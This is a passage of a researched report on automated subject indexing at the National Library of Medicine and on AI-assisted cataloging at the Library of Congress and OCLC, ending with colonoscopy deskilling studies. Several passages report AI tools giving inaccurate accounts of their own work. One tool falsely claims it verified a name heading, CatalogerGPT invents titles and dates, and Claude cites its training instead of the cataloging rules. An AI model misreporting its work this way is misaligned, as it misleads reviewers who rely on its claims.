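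F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 0.73. F1 is always closer to the lower of precision and recall, so software can't get a high score by assigning only a few safe terms or by assigning every term.

NLM compared the two versions on a random sample of about 40,000 articles published between 2017 and 2022:

| Terms | MTIA, F1 | MTIX, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 58% | 74% |
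| Check tags | 62% | 87% |
| Publication types | 67% | 88% |

Most of the improvement came from recall. MTIA had been leaving out about half of the terms that people assigned. In figures that NLM presented in February 2024, recall rose from 49% to 72%, while precision rose only from 74% to 76%.

An F1 of 74% measures agreement with human indexers, who often disagreed with each other, so it does not mean that 26% of the terms are wrong. One indexer might choose a slightly broader term than another or leave out a minor topic. In *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE* (1983), Funk and Reid compared the terms given to articles that had been indexed twice. *MeSH indexing based on automatically generated summaries* (Jimeno-Yepes, Plaza and colleagues, 2013) reports that Funk and Reid found check tags to be the most consistent kind of term. Forty years later, MTIX also does well on check tags. It does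 worse on subheadings, on which indexers agreed least. Even a perfect indexer would score badly on subheadings if the human indexers it was compared with had chosen them inconsistently.

NLM asked indexers to check the disagreements in 185 articles against the full text to see how many were real mistakes. They judged that almost two-thirds of the terms MTIX had added were as good as the original indexing or better, and that only 12% were wrong. Counting the good terms as correct raised precision from 72% to 88%. The terms MTIX had left out were a more serious problem. It should have included almost two-thirds of them, and recall rose by only two points, to 69%.

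This is useful evidence that MTIX's extra terms are mostly sensible. But the indexers examined only the disagreements, so they would have missed any mistake that both the software and the original indexer made. They were also judging terms they had been shown, and it is easier to accept a reasonable term than to think of it. NLM has not published the details. Sticco explained that the team weren't staff scientists and that publishing took too much time.

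### How reviewing can inflate the score

The score also depends on whether the indexer sees the software's terms first. In the earlier example, the software assigned 10 terms to an article. Suppose the indexer had started from that list instead of a blank page, deleted one term, kept another that they would not have chosen, and added two. The final list would have 11 terms, 9 of them from the software, and F1 would be 0.86 instead of 0.73, even though the software's terms were the same.

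NLM's records contain a similar difference. F1 was about 0.88 in the trial that began in 2017, when indexers reviewed the software's terms for every article. When NLM later compared MTIA with ordinary human indexing, F1 was 0.58. Some of this gap must have other causes, since the articles were different and the reviewers in the trial saw only titles and abstracts. But a manager who looked only at the first score would have thought the software matched human indexers much more closely than it did.

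Once people stopped reviewing most of the articles, the apparent score rose to 0.99. Krithara and colleagues call this a "false boost" and say the small amount of reviewing probably contributed. Presumably, an article that nobody reviewed counted as perfect because its final terms were the ones the software had assigned.

NLM said it had trained MTIX only on articles that people had indexed without input from MTIA. But indexers had been seeing suggestions from the original MTI since 2002, so some of the training examples may reflect what that program suggested.

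Researchers are also running out of new human indexing to test software against. From 2013, an annual contest called BioASQ gave teams of researchers the titles and abstracts of new articles before NLM's indexers had finished indexing them. The organizers later scored each team's software against the indexers' terms. In 2022 they ran the contest's indexing task for the last time, as NLM moved to full automation. The final test set had 28 articles, and indexers assigned terms to none of them.

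NLM can still test new software on old articles, but those tests won't show how well it handles new topics. At the February 2024 session, a user asked whether any drop in performance would prompt NLM to act. Sticco replied that NLM had no specific thresholds because it didn't expect performance to decline. The contest gives some reason to doubt that expectation. Scores barely improved in 2020 and 2021, and Krithara and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic, which changed what the journals were writing about.

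### What librarians found

Most of the independent evidence about errors comes from librarians at universities and hospitals, who search MEDLINE every day. Much of it concerns versions of the algorithm that NLM no longer uses.

In *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing*, Chen, Bullard and Giustini (2023) tested the first-line version of MTI from 2011, the only version open to the public. They compared its terms for 20 articles published in 2000 with those assigned by human indexers, who had not yet begun to see the software's suggestions. The software assigned an average of 16.6 terms to ten articles from highly cited journals and 10.2 to ten from less cited journals, a wider gap than the human averages of 13.5 and 11.2. An article on genetic counseling in a nursing journal received four terms from the software and 13 from the indexer, who had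 included nursing ethics. The software also ranked "Male" above "Female" in all six articles for which the indexer had used both.

Twenty articles are too few to establish how often such errors occurred, and the version studied was out of date. The study is still a warning that an average score can hide poor results in smaller fields. A short abstract, such as the nursing article's 83 words, gives the software little text to analyze.

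Amar-Zifkin and colleagues tested MTIA on a much larger sample. They drew 998 articles that it had indexed in February and March 2023 without human review, and excluded 287 that were outside clinical health or had too little information. Two librarians read the title and abstract of each remaining article and listed its main concepts before looking at the terms MTIA had assigned. They found the indexing adequate for 377 of the 711 articles and deficient for 334, or 47%. In 307 cases, MTIA left out an important concept.

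Some of MTIA's mistakes were easy to notice. It gave the term "Copper" to an article about teaching children and their families about chronic urticaria, a skin condition, apparently because the article abbreviated the condition as "CU." It gave the term for cabbages and their relatives to an article about genital warts that looked like cauliflowers. The urticaria article also had no term for education, which was harder to notice because a searcher looking for articles on patient education would never see it.

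MTIA made an error similar to the one in *The Brethren in Moravia* when it assigned "Infant, Newborn" to an article about undernutrition among older adults in Ethiopia. MEDLINE had 275 articles on undernutrition among infants in Ethiopia and only 26 on undernutrition among older adults there, and the software probably took the term from the larger group. The term fits the subject well enough that a hurried reviewer might leave it in place.

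The 47% doesn't show that MTIA was worse than people, because the librarians didn't judge human indexing in the same way. Human indexers might also have failed this test fairly often. The librarians point out that they were not trained indexers and did not check that they had both listed the same concepts. On the other hand, they judged MTIA only on what was in the title and abstract, so they did not penalize it for missing concepts that appeared only in the full text.

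Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2025), in *Filtering failure*, compared the software with people. They studied a common search filter that removes any article indexed with a check tag or other term for animals but not with the tag "Humans." Reviewers use the filter to exclude animal experiments, but it can also remove a study of human patients if the indexing omits "Humans" by mistake. They searched for trials published in 2021 and 2022, collected everything the filter had removed, and had two people check each article.

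| How NLM indexed the articles | Removed by the filter | Human studies among them | Clinical randomized trials among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 4,865 | 205 (4.2%) | 67 (1.4%) |
| Software, then a curator | 3,062 | 69 (2.3%) | 7 (0.2%) |
| People | 2,517 | 56 (2.2%) | 5 (0.2%) |

Many of the articles described both animal and human research, which led people and software to make mistakes. Some mistakes were more typical of the software, which left out "Humans" when an abstract mentioned earlier work on animals, or when people in a diet study had eaten meat or milk.

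The percentages are shares of the articles that the filter removed, so they don't measure the fraction of all human trials a reviewer would lose. NLM also didn't choose the articles to automate at random, so some of the difference may come from the journals. Even so, curated articles had almost the same error rate as human-indexed ones. This is the best evidence here that curation works, at least for check tags and as long as the curators know how to index.

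The results for MTIX are better. In *Still a filtering failure?*, Ostapyk and Epp (2025) repeated the study on articles that MTIX had indexed. Of the 2,285 articles that the filter removed, only 25 (1%) were human studies, and none of those were clinical. The rate for human indexers in the first study was higher, at 2.2%, but the articles came from different years and the second study had no human-indexed group.

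MTIX also seems better at recognizing figures of speech. Wilson (2025), in *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, checked all 1,705 articles to which NLM's software had assigned the term for apple trees, *Malus*, without human review. Of these, 135 (7.9%) had nothing to do with the fruit or the tree, including 80 that contained expressions such as "comparing apples to apples" and 23 that referred to the company Apple.

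Wilson's data show that MTIX did not make these errors, though Giustini and colleagues attribute them to it. MTIX had indexed only 82 of the articles, all of them correctly. That sample is small but probably large enough to show an improvement. About 5% of the articles published in 2023 and 2024 were indexed incorrectly, and at that rate MTIX would have got all 82 right only about 1.5% of the time. Wilson's method could not find articles about real apples that the software had missed, so it does not measure recall.

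Librarians don't yet have a broad independent test of MTIX. In June 2026, Amar-Zifkin and Landry announced in *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer* that they were repeating the earlier study, this time making sure first that the librarians agreed on the concepts. Nobody can say how far the 47% has fallen until they finish.

### Reporting and correcting errors

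NLM learns about errors from its curators, tests on old articles and the public. Librarians complained on social media under the hashtag "#meshfail," and in 2023 one pointed out that the software apparently classified all Quaker parrots as Protestants. A year later, NLM used the same example to show an error that MTIX had learned to avoid. According to *Characterizing curation* (Garlock and Amar-Zifkin, 2026), librarians' reports also led NLM to stop the software from assigning "Emblems and Insignia" to articles that mentioned "red flags."

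People outside NLM found such errors partly because they were looking for different things. In 2023 NLM's curators reviewed a random sample of 100 articles a day, in addition to groups of articles they had singled out. Random sampling is a sensible way to estimate how often common errors occur, but it rarely catches unusual ones. Wilson found 22 articles published in 2023 that wrongly had the term for apple trees. NLM added about 1.28 million articles that year, so curators could expect to see at most one of the 22 in their random samples, while a librarian who searches for "apple" can find them all in an afternoon.

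Relying on users has its own bias. They are more likely to notice and report a ridiculous term than a missing one.

When NLM corrects an article's terms, the correction reaches everyone who uses PubMed, which is an advantage over shared catalog records. But many libraries can check the same catalog record, and MEDLINE has no equivalent. If NLM's curators don't look at an article, its terms depend on the software and on whatever readers report.

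Users can find out how the National Library of Medicine (NLM) indexed an article, though not easily. In PubMed, they can search separately for articles that only software has indexed, those that a curator has reviewed, and those that people indexed entirely. NLM explains that "curated" means a person reviewed the terms and "possibly modified" them. Users can't tell from the label what the curator checked. PubMed shows when a record last changed, but not which terms NLM added or removed.

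To make these changes visible, Garlock and Amar-Zifkin downloaded all 25,439 records that PubMed added over five days, then repeatedly downloaded them again to see what had changed. The label changed from "automated" to "curated" in 1,084 cases and from automated to human indexing in another 110. Together, these are less than 5% of the records, far below the third that NLM says it curates. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because some articles in PubMed never receive MeSH terms and the researchers counted only changes they could observe.

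In 77% of the newly curated records, the curators had not added or removed any MeSH terms. The changelog can't show whether the software had indexed those articles well or automation bias had led the curators to accept its choices too easily.

### What became of the indexers

When NLM announced full automation in 2021, it said human indexers would help refine the software and play a significant part in checking it. Some evidently do. They review clinical trials, systematic reviews, articles about genes and proteins, and cases known to be ambiguous for the software, usually within two weeks of an article's arrival. If NLM really curates a third of its articles, people still review more than 400,000 a year.

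It isn't clear how many curators there are, or how many indexers lost their jobs. NLM's indexers included both staff and contractors, but its announcements and the history by Krithara and colleagues give no headcount before or after the change. Giustini and colleagues found no study of the effect on labor among the publications they reviewed, and the UBC Wiki's *Automated indexing* notes that published figures on NLM's savings in labor and budget are also lacking. We know what an article once cost to index, but not what NLM now spends on the software and curators together.

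We also don't know whether the curators' skills have changed. Krithara and colleagues describe them as experienced, so many probably learned the job by indexing whole articles before 2022. They may be the generation Bainbridge described, which still relies on skills from manual work. Neither the announcements nor the history explains how NLM will train their successors. A newcomer could start by reviewing the software's terms and never have to index an article alone.

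People still do some of the indexing. In Garlock and Amar-Zifkin's project, the 110 articles that changed to human indexing all had new terms. They amount to about 22 articles from each day's arrivals, whereas NLM used to index thousands a day. Twenty-two a day could keep a few people in practice if NLM distributed them for that purpose, but if the same two experts handled them all, other people would get little practice.

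NLM could get more out of this work by having curators index a few hundred new articles a month from the full text before they see the terms MTIX chose. Beginners would get practice, and a senior curator could correct them. The same articles would give NLM fresh examples for new terms and an up-to-date test of the software. At the old estimate of $10 an article, 300 a month would cost $36,000 a year. Comparing the answers and teaching the beginners would add to that, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of indexing everything by hand.

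## Language models as catalogers, and catalogers as reviewers

The software that indexes MEDLINE learned from millions of articles that people had already indexed, and it only has to choose terms. A program that catalogs books has to write the whole record and choose from about 450,000 possible subjects. The Library of Congress has been testing such programs since 2022. The programs copied titles and authors fairly well, but fewer than half of their subject headings matched the ones catalogers had chosen. The Library concluded that catalogers would have to review the output, which raises questions about whether they can review it well and whether using the programs saves them any time.

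### The Library of Congress experiments

The Library receives hundreds of new ebooks a day and has a large backlog. In August 2022 it began a project called Exploring Computational Description to find out whether software could write the records. *Exploring Computational Descriptions for Metadata Creation for E-Books* (Schumann, Kühler and Mergel, 2026) reports that the initial budget was $250,000 and that about 12 catalogers helped with the testing.

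The Library gave a contractor about 23,000 ebooks, mostly in English, and their existing catalog records. More than half came from a program in which the Library catalogs books before publication. The contractor ran the ebooks through five open-source models and compared the results with the existing records. The Library set a threshold of 95% on the F1 measure, which the National Library of Medicine also uses. In *Could Artificial Intelligence Help Catalog Thousands of Digital Library Books?* (2024), an interview with the project's leaders, Caroline Saccucci said that only the Library's own control numbers had met the threshold. On subject headings, a Finnish indexing tool called Annif reached 35%, and large language models reached 26%.

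The second phase, in 2023 and 2024, was harder because the models had to produce complete MARC fields from entire ebooks instead of simple values from marked-up excerpts. According to the Library's presentation *Toward Piloting Computational Description*, the contractor fine-tuned a Mistral language model on 1,570 records and tested it on 400 others. The model got most fields right about 80% of the time or more, but *Exploring Computational Description* (Saccucci and Potter, 2024) reports 46% for subjects. The most recent figures are in the abstract of an August 2025 talk, *Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress*.

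| Results | Titles and authors | Subject headings |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, 2022–23 | 80% to over 95%, depending on the account | 26% to 35% |
| Second phase, 2023–24 | About 80% or more | 46% |
| Reported in August 2025 | Up to 99% | Below 50% |

The rows don't show a clean trend, because the tasks and measures changed. The models also date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. Saccucci thought more training data would help, and the Library supplied nearly 120,000 ebooks for the second phase. But the extra training used only a small fraction of them, so the experiment doesn't show how much difference the rest would have made.

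On the other hand, some of the scores may be too high. Publishers often print the Library's cataloging data on a book's copyright page, so a model that read the whole ebook could have copied the answer. The project team listed this as a question to investigate. A model would not have that help with a book that nobody had cataloged before.

Even a model that met the threshold would leave many errors to find. If it got each of ten fields right 95% of the time, and its mistakes in different fields were unrelated, about 40% of its records (1 − 0.95^10) would contain at least one error.

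### Why a wrong heading can look right

A heading that doesn't match the cataloger's may still be right, as with MEDLINE's terms. The contractor counted only exact matches as correct, so an acceptable alternative scored zero, and so did the right heading with different punctuation. The Library of Congress pointed out that catalogers themselves often agree on subjects less than half the time.

Expert ratings avoid this problem. The German National Library, which also uses Annif, asked subject experts to judge the headings its software had assigned. *Smart enough to mislead* (Frenzel, 2025) reports that, in results from 2021, the experts rated 10% as wrong and 22% as "less useful". These figures aren't directly comparable to a 35% match, because the German library uses a different list of headings and the ratings don't count headings the software left out.

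Exact matching can understate a model's accuracy, but a quick review can overstate it by missing errors. For *TV Socialism*, a book about television in Eastern Europe, a sample record from the Library's prototype has the heading "Television broadcasting—History—20th century—Europe, Eastern." Each part suits the book, but the place should come before "History." A keyword search would still find the book, but a reader browsing the headings for television in Eastern Europe could miss it because the catalog would file this heading apart from the others.

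The rules for building such headings fill more than 300 instruction sheets. *Grounding AI Subject Cataloguing in Standards and Policy* (Chan, 2026) describes an attempt to give a language model access to them. Chan, at the University of Toronto, first connected Anthropic's model Claude to the Library of Congress's live lists of headings and names, which let Claude look up whether a heading existed, read the notes on its use, and check whether the rules allowed a place name after it. This was not enough in preliminary tests. When Chan asked Claude to justify how it had built some headings, its replies attributed them to its training instead of citing the rules.

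Chan is therefore converting the instruction sheets into a form that Claude can search. The planned test will compare six arrangements, from Claude alone to Claude with the live lists and the most carefully organized version of the rules. Subject specialists will help decide the correct answers beforehand, which should make the test fairer than one scored against a single old record. Chan had not reported results by August 2026.

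Looking up headings in the live list can catch invented ones but not badly chosen ones. If a book about Hutterites is assigned the heading "Moravian Church", the lookup will only show that the heading exists, and the rules about word order won't reveal the mistake. A person or program still has to work out from the book that it is about Hutterites.

Chan has also found that people who aren't cataloging specialists tend to make the same kinds of errors as the models. If so, a library that assigns the review to untrained staff may be relying on people who overlook the same mistakes the software makes. Experienced staff can also miss errors when the rules change. "Cats—Juvenile fiction" appears many times in older records, so a model trained on them could reproduce it, and a cataloger who missed the 2026 change would see nothing wrong with it.

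Other recent tests have also found problems. Dobreski and Hastings (2025), in *AI Chatbots and Subject Cataloging*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot a test based on a cataloging textbook. The bibliography *Subject Headings & Controlled Vocabularies* describes the results as poor overall, especially for classification numbers, which were often too broad or for the wrong topic. Heng, Lampron and Han (2026), in *Generative AI Meets Cataloging Practice*, tested four chatbots on a small set of items. Detailed instructions and a sample record improved the output, particularly its formatting, but all four still had limitations. Better formatting is useful, but it also removes some clues that might have made a reviewer suspicious.

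### How a cataloger reviews a suggestion

In the Library's second prototype phase, the cataloger saw the ebook and the draft record together. For each subject heading the model proposed, the software searched the official list for headings with similar meanings. It did this by converting every heading into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for headings with similar meanings. It then ranked the closest matches and showed records for related books, so the cataloger could see how others had treated the topic.

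Reviewers marked each suggestion as acceptable, too broad, too narrow or wrong, and could add a comment. "Television" would be too broad for a book on Eastern European television, and "Television—Poland" would be too narrow if the book also covered Hungary. In a finished system of this kind, the cataloger would choose a better heading and the developers would use the corrections to improve the model.

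The reviewers left about 250 comments on suggestions they had marked as wrong. They often complained that a heading's parts were in the wrong order, that it was in the wrong field, or that the model had supplied only its ending. They also marked headings wrong for being too broad or too narrow, although the form had separate choices for those. Developers who train a model on these labels would need to read the comments too, since "wrong" could mean a misplaced place name or a completely mistaken topic.

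Saccucci and Potter do not include headings for the wrong topic in their list of typical problems. The models may rarely have made that mistake, or the reviewers may have missed it. The Library could find out by planting some wrong headings among the suggestions and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Seeing related books could help a reviewer, but it could also reinforce a mistake. If the model suggested "Moravian Church" for *The Brethren in Moravia*, a search for similar headings and books might well return mostly material on the Moravian Church. These results would seem to support the heading, even though they all came from the same error.

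OCLC has added suggested subject headings, Dewey numbers and Library of Congress classification numbers to its two cataloging programs, Record Manager and Connexion, which many catalogers use every day. According to Information Today's *OCLC introduces new AI tools to make cataloging faster and smarter*, libraries decide which kinds of suggestions to show, and catalogers can accept or ignore each one. The suggestions are based on WorldCat's records, and catalogers' choices help improve later suggestions.

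Catalogers in OCLC's pilot described the tool as a "safety net" that catches details they had missed. It can work that way if the cataloger decides on the subjects before looking at the suggestions. But if a cataloger accepts a plausible but wrong heading, the tool could learn to treat it as correct, so a careless reviewer might make future suggestions worse for everyone. OCLC could reduce this risk by giving more weight to the choices of catalogers who have done well on books whose correct headings are already known.

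### Does checking save time?

Catalogers in OCLC's pilot reported saving up to 20 minutes per title. By OCLC's estimates, saving the full 20 minutes would make original cataloging as quick as copy cataloging, but that figure is a best case and is self-reported.

The time a draft record saves depends on how much of the work the reviewer repeats. Suppose a book takes 40 minutes to catalog, 10 for the description and 30 for the subjects and classification. With a draft record, the cataloger can check the description against the title page in 5 minutes. If the cataloger then glances at the subject headings for 2 minutes and accepts them, the book takes 7 minutes instead of 40. But if the cataloger reads enough of the book to judge the headings independently, that part may still take nearly 30 minutes, because a good suggestion saves some of the time spent finding the right wording but not the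 time spent reading. In this example, most of the 33 minutes saved by the quick review come from skipping the reading that would reveal the Hutterites.

Frenzel, a metadata analyst at the London School of Economics, found that thoroughly checking a record takes at least as long as creating it. Frenzel's library tried using AI to assign codes from a classification of economics research, but this saved no time because staff had to check the output. Staff still found the tool useful, but felt they had become less able to assign codes without it and less familiar with the classification as a whole. This is worrying, though it is only the staff's impression.

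*Prompting Generative AI to Catalog* (Aycock, 2025) describes a trial on nearly a hundred ebooks of conference papers that had no records in WorldCat. Aycock used CatalogerGPT, a version of ChatGPT for writing catalog records. It cut one 13-digit ISBN to nine digits and often invented paper titles. When Aycock supplied an example record that contained a wrong code, CatalogerGPT copied the code into the next record. The project took longer than expected and required more than 25 prompts.

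Aycock, who no longer catalogs regularly, also drafted nine of the records by hand in 15 minutes, while the free version of CatalogerGPT allowed only three records a day. This comparison overstates the advantage of working by hand, since the volumes were very similar and the handmade drafts needed more work. A paid version would have removed the daily limit, and a newer model would probably make fewer transcription errors. But Aycock could spot the errors quickly because of years of cataloging experience, which a subscription doesn't provide.

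In an early trial, staff also have to learn to use the tool. A Library of Congress staff member interviewed by Schumann and colleagues said that some AI projects can be more work at first than "just" cataloging the item, but expected them to go more smoothly later. Frenzel cites a survey from early 2024, a long time ago for this technology, in which most cataloging professionals had not found AI tools significantly helpful for either quality or efficiency. *AI in Technical Services Revisited 2025*, a bibliography by Timothy Hasin, summarizes a later literature review, which found that published papers were generally optimistic but lacked compelling experimental evidence. The review recommended benchmarks for both human and AI-assisted cataloging.

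### Who will be able to check?

OCLC brought together library managers to discuss how they might use AI in cataloging. Seven of them, from Australia, Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom, considered the main cataloging workflow. *Backlogs and beyond* (Proffitt and Dortmund, 2025) describes their discussions, including two problems relevant to whether libraries will have people who can check AI's work.

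Beginners have traditionally learned by creating brief records, which AI could now create instead. The managers asked how new catalogers would then develop the skills to evaluate what AI produces. Aycock cites an estimate that a cataloger needs three to five years of experience to become an expert. A library that gave all its brief records to software today might therefore not notice a shortage of experts for several years, especially if its current ones stayed.

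Libraries also want AI most where they have the fewest people to check it. Many English-speaking libraries lack staff who can catalog books in Arabic or Chinese, for example. AI can propose a transliteration, but a library without those staff can't judge whether it is right. Proffitt and Dortmund call this a "double challenge," because the library doesn't fully trust the tool and lacks the language skills to correct it.

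The managers suggested asking students and faculty who know the language to help, in return for pay, course credit or public acknowledgment. A university may have many Arabic speakers who could catch a garbled title or explain what a book is about. Most would not know the rules for subject headings, so a cataloger would have to work with them. This seems more promising than having either check the record alone, but the library would have to keep finding new helpers as students graduated.

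Bryant and Dortmund report that some catalogers in the wider group also wondered whether reviewing more and creating less would make them worse at noticing subtle errors. In their example, somebody gave an AI tool a description of an archive and asked for names checked against the Library of Congress's authority file. The tool returned "Bukowski, Charles, 1920-1994" with a statement that the heading had been verified. The authorized heading is just "Bukowski, Charles." The dates make the wrong heading look more complete than the right one, and a reviewer who believed the statement would not look it up.

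Recording that AI contributed a heading could prompt someone to check it. OCLC now has instructions for recording this in WorldCat, but catalogers have to check the note too, because CatalogerGPT often put the wrong date in its note about using AI. The managers were also unsure when a record should stop counting as AI's work and become an ordinary "cataloger-reviewed" one. That phrase is misleading if a cataloger corrects the title but never considers the subject. Listing the fields the cataloger had checked would help other libraries more.

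### Relief, safeguards and refusal

For many managers, the strongest reason to use AI is the backlog of uncataloged books. Readers can't find these books, so even a brief record with some mistakes may be a great improvement, and a cataloger can complete it later. This is a good argument if someone does return to the record, or if the library accepts that some records will stay incomplete.

The managers' idea of using AI to choose the best shared record is riskier. They suggested that software might consider how many libraries hold the item, but a high count is weak evidence that any of them have checked the record. Bryant and Dortmund's example of saved staff time, equivalent to one and a half full-time jobs at the University of Calgary, comes from a chatbot, not cataloging.

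The Program for Cooperative Cataloging (PCC) set up a task group in September 2024 to write principles for using AI. The group was instructed to emphasize that AI should "augment, not replace" catalogers and was not a viable way to reduce staff. *Robots in the Catalog* (Oliver and Echols, 2026) reports that the PCC's policy committee approved draft principles in March 2025 and that the group finished its work that December. The American Library Association's *AI in Cataloging and Metadata* lists the main ideas: people should guide and review AI's output, libraries should keep their existing standards, and AI should benefit both cataloging work and society.

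These principles would rule out publishing AI-generated records unread, but the PCC can't stop a library from cutting its staff. They also don't solve the training problem. The instructions describe AI as taking over the "more rudimentary and repetitive" parts of the work, which are the parts beginners can do. The task group was also asked to help develop training about AI. Such training may help catalogers write better prompts, but they would still need to learn subject analysis.

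Blueher, who manages cataloging at the Metropolitan Museum of Art's Watson Library, rejects the reviewer's role altogether. In *To Err Is Human, to Detect Errors Is Human-in-the-Loop*, published in January 2026 by Atla, an association of theological libraries, Blueher argues that catalogers would give up the intellectual part of their work and become proofreaders for a machine. Libraries would need few of these reviewers, so many catalogers would lose their jobs. Blueher thinks assurances about keeping a human in the loop are only temporary, and also objects to AI's energy use.

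Blueher reports never having met a cataloger who wanted such a job, but the Library of Congress reports that catalogers who tested its prototypes were enthusiastic. Neither group is representative. The Library's testers were volunteers trying out a new tool, not reviewing its output every day for years. Copy catalogers already spend much of their time checking other people's records, so reviewing is not necessarily intolerable. But if Blueher is right that reviewing is boring, libraries may find it hard to recruit and keep the people who are best at it.

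### Learning by grading AI's records

Beginners might be able to learn from AI's mistakes instead of their own. In *Integration of generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) in metadata training*, Zavalina (2026) describes an exercise in a graduate course at the University of North Texas in spring 2025. Students first judged samples of existing records from digital collections. They then asked an AI tool to describe a research paper they had already read, using Dublin Core, a much simpler standard than MARC. Finally, they graded the result for accuracy, completeness and consistency.

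Fourteen students submitted the assignment, and one failed to generate a record. Twelve of the other 13 found errors, including as many as 11 accuracy errors in a single record. One student found none in a record that contained several. Most students missed at least some errors, and in one case the AI had described the wrong paper. Three students wrote detailed comments saying that the exercise had taught them about writing prompts and made them more confident with AI.

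Zavalina concludes that the exercise helps students develop analytical and troubleshooting skills. It probably gives them useful practice, but without a comparison group or a later test, the results don't show how much they learned. Their greater confidence is not good evidence of learning either, since most of them had overlooked errors. They had also taken two earlier courses and already knew how to create records, so the exercise can't show whether grading could replace that experience.

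The students had all worked on different records, so it is hard to compare how many errors they caught. Zavalina has since introduced a version for undergraduates in which the whole class describes the same children's ebook, and an exercise using MARC for maps, photographs and video games. A teacher could also have half of a beginning class write records while the other half graded AI's records for the same number of hours. Both halves would then look for planted errors in records for books they had never seen. If the graders did as well as the writers, including on headings like "Moravian Church," libraries would have less reason to worry about giving the brief records to AI.

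## Does assistance weaken the unaided skill of experts and beginners?

Frenzel's colleagues felt that using an AI tool had left them less able to assign subject codes without it, but nobody tested this. Cataloging researchers have counted staff and errors but have seldom tested how well people work once the aid is removed. Researchers in medicine, programming and education have run such tests. In the best-known case, experienced doctors in Poland found fewer growths unaided after their clinics introduced AI than they had before. A later trial in Norway found no such loss, and in some experiments people learned more with AI than without it.

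### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. Detection software analyzes the camera's video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth.

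Four Polish centers began using such software in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared the examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives the main results:

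| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

At these rates, the doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per thousand. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but its size is uncertain. The odds of finding an adenoma (examinations with one divided by examinations without) fell from 0.40 to 0.29, a ratio of 0.73. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex, the ratio was 0.69.

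The other rows are less clear. The fall in adenomas per examination could be due to chance, and the doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often as before. But they found only about 50 of these in the first period and 40 in the second, too few to rule out a real change.

The software was off during all these examinations, so the doctors weren't accepting its wrong suggestions. They may have got used to waiting for the software to draw its box. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes traveled a shorter distance across the screen when detection software was on. This habit would explain the drop if it persisted with the software off, but the experiment didn't test that.

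### Other explanations for the drop

The study had no comparison group of similar clinics without AI, so any other change at the time could have caused the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Busier doctors may have been more tired or spent less time on each patient. Osmani also doubted that doctors with almost three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Allan Tucker, another AI researcher, noted that the endoscopy department underwent major changes during the study.

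According to Zhou, the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the looking. Those times would help test the workload explanation.

The patients also differed, with women making up 62% of the first group and 55% of the second. But doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this difference should have raised the second rate, not lowered it. Selection is a more serious problem. Zhou could not tell from the paper whether every patient examined without AI had been assigned by date. If doctors sometimes chose to use the software on patients who seemed likely to have growths, the patients examined without it would have had fewer growths.

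Some doctors accepted the result but disputed what it meant. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that people with a reliable tool sensibly shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the intestine. They thought this becomes dangerous only if a hospital doesn't preserve the skills it needs when the tool fails. Their argument is reasonable, but the original study didn't measure whether the doctors had become better at anything else.

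The researchers replied to the letters that their work was "hypothesis-generating" and that trials would have to establish whether the effect was real. They didn't discuss workload, which the letters had apparently not raised. They also noted that the effect, if real, could make AI look better than it is. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of examinations before AI arrives and in 30% with its help. If using AI lowers their unaided rate to 22%, a trial that compares aided and unaided examinations at the same clinics will show a gain of 8 points instead of 2. In 44 randomized trials that Zhou cites, the rates were 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without, but nobody can tell how much of that gap arose this way without knowing whether the unaided doctors had been using AI.

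The study is good evidence that unaided detection fell at these clinics, but weaker evidence that AI caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

### A trial that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori was an author of both this trial and the Polish study. The Norwegian researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more:

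| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, mainly because the doctors who found the most polyps did more of the examinations in the last phase. After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03, or practically no change. They didn't adjust this ratio for differences between patients, who were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make polyps more likely, so they could have hidden a small loss. For the experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93. Its 95% interval, 0.76 to 1.12, excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one. The Polish interval was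 0.53 to 0.89, so a true ratio of 0.8 would be compatible with both studies.

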